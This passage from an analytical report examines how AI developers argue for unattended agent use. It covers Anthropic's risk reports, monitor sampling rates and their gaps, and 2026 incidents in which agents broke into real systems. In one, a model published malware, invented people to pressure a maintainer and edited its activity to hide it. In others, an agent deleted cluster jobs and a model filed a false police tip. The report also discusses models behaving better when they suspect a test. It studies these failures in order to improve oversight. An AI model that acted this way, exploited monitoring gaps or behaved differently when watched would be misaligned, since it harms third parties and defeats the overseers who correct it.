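| The audit still works on the model | Reasoning ability improves by at least three months' worth of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one covered |

Anthropic used the list to decide which models the case covered. Opus 4.1, a modest upgrade, met the conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't, because Sonnet was more capable and both models recognised more often that they were being tested. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report, so the published case didn't cover its newest models.

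The first condition in the table is the hardest to apply. Anthropic doesn't define "enough depth", and if a team gradually reads less of a model's work, there may never be a point when the premise obviously fails. A measurement would help, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers find.

Anthropic allowed small-scale use of a new model before its audit, provided that people closely supervised any access with real-world effects. An unattended trial of an unaudited model would have broken that condition.

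### February 2026: with and without operators

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 covers the whole company but focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which employees were using "both with and without human operators". Anthropic describes the model as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. It also says the model can do long software engineering tasks to a high standard.

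These hours aren't directly comparable with the pilot's "tens of minutes", because the pilot gave the time the model works and these hours are the time a person would need, which may be much longer. But Anthropic no longer says plainly that the model fails after tens of minutes. It claims more narrowly that the model has limited capabilities on long software tasks and a limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down. The other three claims are that experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them make dangerous goals unlikely, that an alignment assessment found none, and that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment.

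Anthropic also describes two extremes. If models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work, and people were always heavily involved in reviewing it, serious sabotage would be very unlikely. If models routinely did substantial technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, serious sabotage would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on the monitoring. Opus 4.6 evidently fell between the two. Anthropic kept the risk rating at "very low but not negligible" and still listed staff noticing things in ordinary use among its safeguards.

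Two months later it published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier versions of the model had been willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases had actively obscured what they did. Anthropic rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models, and said it hoped to extend its internal monitoring.

### August 2026: eight claims

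The next full report came out on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its main subjects are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use. The part on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
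2. Known misalignment has a low expected harm.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. Unknown misalignment that is severe but depends on context has a low expected harm.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatens a catastrophe, Anthropic is likely to mitigate the harm.
6. If unknown pervasive misalignment does, Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate the harm.
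7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses a low risk.

Misalignment here roughly means processing inside a model that could affect what the model does and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to Anthropic's principles for the model. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it occurs only under conditions narrow enough that training and testing could plausibly miss them.

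Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through the document claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains how the claims fit together. Anthropic divides misalignment into the three kinds in claims 2 to 4 and treats the risk from each as a product of three factors. As a formula,

R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃,

where p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h the harm to expect if it does, and u the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Claims 2 to 4 are about p and h, and claims 5 and 6 are about u. Claim 1 supports most of the others.

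Staff noticing problems affects two of the factors. If employees use a model for months and see nothing alarming, that is evidence for a lower p. If they would catch an attempt in time to stop it, u is also lower. An unattended run weakens both effects unless something else observes it. Claim 5, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a model would have to think about sabotage so much before succeeding even once that somebody or something would catch it. The chance of catching it depends on how much of the models' work Anthropic checks.

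### How much the monitors check

Mowshowitz reproduces Anthropic's description of its offline monitoring, in which Claude models check internal use. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, and another also reads what the agent received:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Responses with written-out reasoning, from the most common agent software | All, for most users |
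| Other responses with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Requests and responses from the most common coding agents, where a tool call might have a significant effect | 25%, for most users |
| Anything the first monitor has flagged | All |
| Other traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | A further 0.02%, not consistently |
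| Some uses other than coding | None, though Anthropic logs most of them |

This is a large improvement on 2025, when the monitor ran on a tenth of Claude Code's edits and commands. But coverage is highest for the most common tools, so full coverage of one kind of traffic is little evidence that an experimental agent built for a single project is well monitored. Anthropic had already said in the pilot that it expected experimental agents to have more access and less monitoring than Claude Code, and it estimated that simple add-on monitoring for them could cut the risk by as much as half.

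If an agent makes 100 calls to the model and each has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, a monitor will examine at least one of them 18% of the time. But if the harm lies in one particular call, the monitor has only a 0.2% chance of examining it. If the selection rate were 25%, the monitor would almost certainly examine some part of the run but still miss the harmful call three times out of four. A sample can therefore show that a model often misbehaves without revealing most of the individual cases. Even when the harmful call is selected, the monitor still has to recognise the harm.

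For example, Anthropic found the test runs that reached real systems in 2026 only when it reviewed old records after an incident at OpenAI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report's cybersecurity sections, places those runs in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

At the end of this process, researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. They had also read about 50 of the roughly 15,000 runs from the first week of Opus 4's use inside Anthropic. The company's use of agents has grown enormously since then. Fifty could still be enough if the software reliably picks the worst runs. Before anything reaches a person, a second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz thinks random losses would be acceptable, because a model that misbehaved repeatedly would still get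 caught, but he worries that the losses follow a pattern.

Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. Mowshowitz would give every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. No type of output would then be certain to go unchecked, although a rate as low as 0.02% would reveal only frequent misbehaviour.

Code review has changed too. In 2025, people reviewed code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases. The August report describes a review based on Claude Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz infers from this that people no longer do most of the reviewing. If he is right, one of the pilot's conditions may be close to failing, but it could still hold if experts study the work that matters most for safety. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to say who reviews each critical area and how thoroughly.

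### The deleted jobs

Section 5.2.5 of the August report describes an incident where almost none of these safeguards applied. An Anthropic employee whose use of AI wasn't logged or monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting further agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions still in force, the agent started these sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and they too ran unmonitored. One of them then deleted many other jobs on the cluster. The deletions led to its discovery, and Anthropic shut it down.

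The employee had supplied at least one of the five things an operator can contribute, namely the task. No one approved the agent's actions, because the permission checks were off. Noticing the problem depended on seeing the damage. Stopping the agent worked, but too late to save the jobs.

Mowshowitz writes that the deletion was accidental, adding "we think". It's hard to be more certain because nobody was logging the agent. An investigator with a full record could see what the agent had read, how it understood its instructions and whether it knew whose jobs it was deleting. Otherwise, a clumsy attempt to free up computing power may be indistinguishable from something more worrying. Logs are therefore worth keeping for later investigation, even where nobody has time to read them routinely.

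Somebody noticed the incident, which can be taken as weak support for the argument that somebody will notice harm. But a deleted job is unusually conspicuous, because its owner is waiting for the result. If the agent had instead copied a sensitive file or slightly altered the data for an experiment, everybody's jobs would have finished as normal. People are most likely to notice harm that interrupts them, and the main risks in the pilot, such as hidden weaknesses in code and subtly poor research, do not interrupt anyone.

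An accident of this kind also falls outside Anthropic's current definition of the threat. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, but in August it excluded honest mistakes. Under the August definition, the incident isn't evidence that Claude is misaligned, so it doesn't count against claims 2 to 4. It does bear on claim 5, because a misaligned agent in the same position would have had the same access, and Anthropic's monitors would have missed it too.

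The August report describes other failures that went unnoticed because they didn't interrupt anyone. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons didn't run on conversations with outside contractors who were rating its answers. This affected about 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 people. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive model behaviour out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. In a smaller case, Claude declined to do part of a safety experiment, and researchers found out three days later, when one of them read through the notebook. Somebody eventually found each of these failures, so they can't show how many others remain.

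Anthropic has since narrowed some of the gaps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it reported that it had extended offline monitoring to most of its other internal agent use and was building controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls address the deleted jobs more directly than offline monitoring does, because they apply before an agent acts.

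### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It said its eight claims probably still supported "very low", but it changed the rating because it was less certain after the cybersecurity test incidents. The incidents thus led Anthropic to trust its whole argument a little less, even though the argument didn't directly address cybersecurity. That seems right, because they showed that agents could do something serious without anyone at Anthropic noticing.

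Mowshowitz agrees that the rating had to rise but would have chosen "medium". He still considers a near-term catastrophe unlikely, but reading the arguments made him somewhat less confident because he had expected better ones. He points out that claim 8 already rates one part of the risk as "low", so the total could hardly have been "very low".

He also objects to claim 6. If misalignment were pervasive and Anthropic still didn't know about it, the audits and monitors would all have missed it, and it would be odd to expect the same safeguards to limit the harm. In the formula, u has to be the fraction that goes unprevented after detection has failed, which is probably much higher than the fraction in ordinary use. Anthropic partly allows for this by claiming only that mitigation is "somewhat likely".

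Claim 1 creates a similar dependence. Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert capabilities. The tests behind claim 1 mostly detect models that reveal such capabilities, and a model that had them might recognise the tests. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the claim is probably true for now.

He doubts claim 5 for a more practical reason. Anthropic already sees its models misbehave in small ways and tolerates it. An early sign of something dangerous might look like another small misbehaviour, so catching the model once would achieve little if nobody realised it was serious. The pilot gives some grounds for this worry, because staff were less likely to investigate failures that were rare and had no clear path to a catastrophe.

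Against claim 7, he argues that a list of dangers someone has already thought of is poor evidence of how the company would handle one it hadn't foreseen. The list has also shrunk, from nine pathways in the pilot to eight in the later reports, which omit the one in which a model leaks confidential information to damage its developer. Anthropic had called that the pathway it was least able to rule out, though also the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

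Mowshowitz still considers the report moderately good news, because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept private. His judgement assumes that the published failures are representative of the ones Anthropic knows about.

### What METR could check

Readers of the public report can't test that assumption, but outside reviewers might be able to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments at each stage. For *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. METR (2026) also used an unredacted text to review Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

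The review of the August report had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments without altering its conclusions.

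Reviewers with only the document can judge whether its claims follow from the evidence it presents, but not whether the monitoring covers what Anthropic says it covers or whether the list of incidents is complete. A favourable review on that basis would support the argument much more than it would support the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators in October, and they expect different terms in future.

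Earlier, a METR staff member had tested the monitoring itself and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, but Claude Opus, which was helping him edit, then pointed out that it also meant Anthropic knew of worse weaknesses.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want independent evaluators to do such tests routinely, from inside the companies. They observe that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and propose six claims for evaluators to check. Among them are that monitors cover every internal setting, that they would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last of these matters for Anthropic because its monitors are also Claude models. On the first, the August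 figures already supply a defeater, since some internal use had no monitor at all.

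## AI test runs that reached real systems in 2026

Developers usually test an agent in an isolated environment with invented targets before they let it work alone. Thousands of runs without trouble are good evidence for an assurance case only if the environment was actually isolated, someone would have noticed trouble, and the agent behaves the same way outside tests. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both discovered that agents in their tests had acted against real people or organisations. One of these incidents had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

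### An internet connection nobody knew about

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, affecting three organisations in total.

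All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but it hadn't limited where they could look. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic had also left off its usual filters and monitoring against misuse to measure what the models could do, though the models kept their safety training.

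Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. Over four runs it collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that inspect new software. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated, partly because the system clock showed 2026.

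An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record.

In a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, according to Anthropic. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no person taking part. In an attended session, the model could at least have sent somebody a request to end the task.

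### AISI's test with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to match what a capable human attacker could do. It didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

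Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

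The maintainer who refused the change had no part in the test and was reviewing one proposal from a stranger, unlike a developer answering a stream of approval prompts. The refusal mildly supports arguments that rely on review of finished work, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers would catch such changes.

One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These runs were therefore not independent trials, although test statistics usually treat them as such. Anthropic found no coordination or concealment in its own four incidents.

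### A false tip to the police

In October, Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, this time on ordinary websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police and Anthropic confirmed the incident, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

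Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A person would probably have understood that "destructive" covers a false witness statement in a murder case. Filters against cyberattacks would have been little help because they aren't designed to catch such a statement.

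The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. In other cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach data that the owner charged for.

### How long discovery took

| Incident | What led to its discovery | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity challenge | A general security alarm | Up to three days |
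| False police tip | Anthropic found it in its test logs | 72 days |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | A review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Staff were collecting records for METR | About seven months |

Nobody discovered the problem in any of these cases by watching the agent work. AISI's alarm went off because the agent was sending data out through an anonymity network to get around a website's restrictions. An agent that used an ordinary connection might not have set it off. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm. Its controls for stopping agents were adequate, but it lacked monitoring designed to watch the test.

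Anthropic usually checked only a sample of test records, and only afterwards, so the runs had ended long before anybody could have stopped them. By 30 July, the company had made contact with two of the three outside organisations affected in the first incidents, and neither had detected the activity. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the false tip either. It dates the submission to 18 July and Anthropic's discovery to 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

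Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and identified the three incidents the next day. But the review missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of training and testing for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

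Finding four out of four is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like. It reported the scan in September, and the false police tip came to light later that month. Either the scan hadn't covered or hadn't flagged that run, or Anthropic had judged the tip less severe than a break-in.

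### Telling the agent that its target is real

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. If so, telling them they were online would probably have prevented the attacks.

In September, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The company had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident alone, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1% of the pieces. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and describes the willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a task as recklessness.

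AISI tested the effect of correct information more directly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced the record so far with a summary, as agent software often does in long runs, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The agent then continued with simulated tools, so it couldn't harm anyone.

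Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, just as it had with none. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it needed only about four clarifications to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, while Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack.

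Telling the model not to attack worked better than giving it information. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, which is too high for an assurance case to rely on the instruction alone.

Instructions can also lose their effect as a run continues. In an experiment on its own incident, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 steps, and an operator who leaves an agent running overnight normally writes all the restrictions at the start. However, the reminders came when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, and a restriction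 given before it made the plan might have stayed effective for longer.

Anthropic did find one piece of information that always stopped the model from publishing the malicious software by its original route: an unambiguous statement in a tool's output that the model was dealing with a live system on the public internet. This result may differ from AISI's because the statement came right before the decision, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a longer summary and came after the agent had already acted against the maintainer.

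An attending operator who questioned Mythos 5 early would have received a useful warning but would still have had to stop the run. Anthropic paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite some risk of harm, it withdrew its admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

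An operator could also have made things worse. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environment was closed, so if the model had asked whether the internet was real, their staff might have said no.

### What carries over to ordinary work

The rates from these tests don't estimate how often a deployed agent would attack somebody. Anthropic's rate was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and AISI's was ten in 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate was almost 2,000 times higher because it deliberately opened the connection, used a very hard challenge and ran Mythos 5 in a third of its runs. Anthropic's rate is also hard to interpret because its July account doesn't give the number of runs that actually had internet access.

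Simulations of the incidents are also inconclusive. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The scenarios and definitions of harm differed, and the results apparently depend heavily on such choices.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything and its filters would be on. That is plausible for the break-ins but less reassuring about the police tip, where a commercially available model was doing harmless-sounding work on the web and nobody had asked it to attack or deceive anyone.

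The incidents show that an agent can work for many hours with a wrong picture of its environment without anybody correcting it. A coding agent could similarly mistake a customer database for a test copy. AISI (2026) considers the investigation relevant beyond testing because models increasingly carry out long tasks without human supervision. An assurance case for such work should therefore not assume that the agent will recognise when its actions have real consequences, even if the evidence is available to it.

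A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested a new offline monitor of this kind, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Claude Code's auto mode, whose reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the first three incidents, and Anthropic's cyber filters would have blocked all three.

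### Agents that suspect a test

Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 scenarios, but the improvement is hard to interpret:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

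The two zero results have different explanations. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable.

Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment rather than from recognising the test.

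GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The test may overestimate a model's misconduct if the model treats its targets as fake, since it may attack them more readily than real ones. The test may also underestimate misconduct, because a model that treats the run as a test of its conduct may behave better than usual.

By December the second problem had become acute. In the testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. To see what this does to the evidence, let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, x its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and y its rate in the others. The tester measures

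t = ax + (1 − a)y.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test (x = 0) but does something harmful in 5% of other runs (y = 5%). If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs (a = 0.96), the tester measures a harm rate of 0.2%. If it rarely suspected a test in real work, the rate there would be close to 5%, or 25 times as high. More runs of the same test wouldn't reveal the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often one of its models thought it was in a simulation during real internal work. That figure is for a different model and a different kind of suspicion, but it suggests that a can be far lower outside tests.

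The 96% doesn't show that x and y differ, because a model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would have. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of how such awareness affects Mythos 5.2's behavior. Anthropic does report that in 43% of its audit records, signs inside the model linked a choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. This suggests that suspicion sometimes affects the model's choices, but doesn't show whether it makes the model safer or by how much.

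An author who wants to use test results for an unattended agent could separately report the runs in which the model didn't suspect a test. With a = 0.96, only about 40 of 1,000 clean runs would qualify, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Those runs may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test. Records from real work avoid part of this problem if somebody checks them.

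### Safeguards adopted since

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a live monitor that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks any flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It thus takes over the operator's job of noticing and stopping such actions. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour from the 2026 incidents, although it developed them with those incidents in mind. Their performance on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct is less certain.

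Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. The environment should have no internet access by default, and the testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and confirm that somebody can solve the challenge. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment that may be false. AISI's replay supports that advice.

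AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

These measures focused on cyber tests, and the incidents on ordinary websites became known only afterwards. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, it will learn less from those evaluations about how its agents behave on live websites, where its customers use them.

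## Self-driving cars: removing the safety driver

Self-driving car companies have had to argue in public that a machine that works under supervision can also work without it. They usually test with a safety driver first and remove the driver later. The supervised miles are an important part of their evidence that the car can drive without one, but whenever the safety driver took over, nobody saw what the car would have done otherwise.

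### What a safety driver does

A safety driver sits behind the wheel while the software drives, and takes control when something looks wrong. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the job at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Because the driver doesn't steer or plan the route, they can concentrate on the road and on how the car responds to it. Waymo picks people with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving, restricts their phone use and continually monitors them for drowsiness. The driver supervises the car but doesn't approve its actions in advance, and may have only a second or two to intervene.

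On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code, the driver was supervising a system in which she seldom had to intervene.

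Uber had made the car depend more on its safety driver. It had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the crew from two people to one. Managers could check video of their drivers but rarely did. An assurance case that relies on a safety driver therefore needs evidence that drivers actually watch the road. Its author should also ask which other safeguards the company removed because a driver was present.

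### California's two testing permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The first driverless testing rule dates from 1 April 2018, two weeks after the Uber crash, according to the history notes in the California Code of Regulations. The DMV replaced its rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that companies must complete the stages in order. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one.

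Separate permits make sense because the two kinds of testing need different safety claims. With a driver aboard, the company has to show that the car and the driver are safe together. Without one, it has to show that the car is safe with whatever takes over the driver's jobs. The January draft of the testing rules, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), goes through these jobs in detail:

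| Job of the safety driver | What takes it over |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision within seconds | The driving software alone |
| Stopping when something fails | An automatic move to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition |
| Helping a car that can't work out how to continue | A remote assistant, who can send advice over a data link that the company monitors |
| Dealing with police and fire crews | A telephone line and a voice link in the car, with staff who answer within 30 seconds |
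| Answering for traffic violations | The manufacturer, which receives a notice from the police |

Under the draft, a remote assistant can bring a driverless car in California to a controlled stop. The company has to say how many staff are available and how quickly they respond. It also has to report the longest delay on the data link and explain what the car does if the link fails. An assistant watching delayed video can't be relied on to prevent a collision, so the company's argument that the car avoids collisions can't depend on the assistant.

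Both testing permits require a safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. In the January draft, four of the areas apply only when there is no driver: the conditions the car is built for, remote operations, interactions with emergency crews, and misuse by passengers.

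The DMV has to decide whether a car poses an "unreasonable risk", and it has a lot of discretion because the rules don't define the term. Still, the old federal system was weaker. Companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment, regulators didn't approve or comment on it, and according to Covington most companies submitted high-level descriptions of their products.

A permit also covers only the operation the company described. Seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation or new days of operation, require a modified permit. The California DMV's draft would require another 25,000 miles with a safety driver before most light vehicles can get a modified permit.

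### Simulating what would have happened

Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles without a crash, and its safety driver took over 50 times. The crash record would be the same whether the car, without the driver, would have handled all 50 situations perfectly or crashed in every one. Counting takeovers doesn't show how many crashes the driver prevented either, because drivers take over for many harmless reasons, and a cautious driver does so more often.

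Waymo's answer was to simulate the seconds after each takeover. Schwall and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Start from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover, and run the driving software that was in the car that day.
2. Compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else. If they never overlap, count no contact.
3. If they do overlap, replace the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
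4. If there is still contact, estimate how severe it would be from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step matters because other people react to the car. In the paper's example, a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian doesn't want to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. If a simulation makes the Waymo car keep slowing but replays the recorded path of the vehicle behind, that vehicle will hit the Waymo, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

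The paper covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them from January 2019 to September 2020. It counts every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car:

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Some chance of injury, an airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
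| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Of the 17 contacts that might have hurt somebody, 13 were simulated, so leaving out the simulations would have hidden most of them. In each of the eight most severe contacts, another road user had broken a rule or made an error.

These figures also give a rough catch rate for safety drivers. Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, though the paper counts two of them as simulated because they would have been worse without the takeover. A safety driver was at the wheel in 19 of the 20, and takeovers prevented another 27 contacts. The drivers therefore prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%, and without them there would have been about 2.4 times as many. In eight of the 19, somebody ran into the back of a stopped Waymo, which a safety driver could hardly have prevented.

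The one driverless contact is very weak evidence about whether the simulations were right. At a rate of 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, about 0.5 contacts would be expected in 65,000 miles, so zero or one would have been unsurprising.

### What the simulations assume

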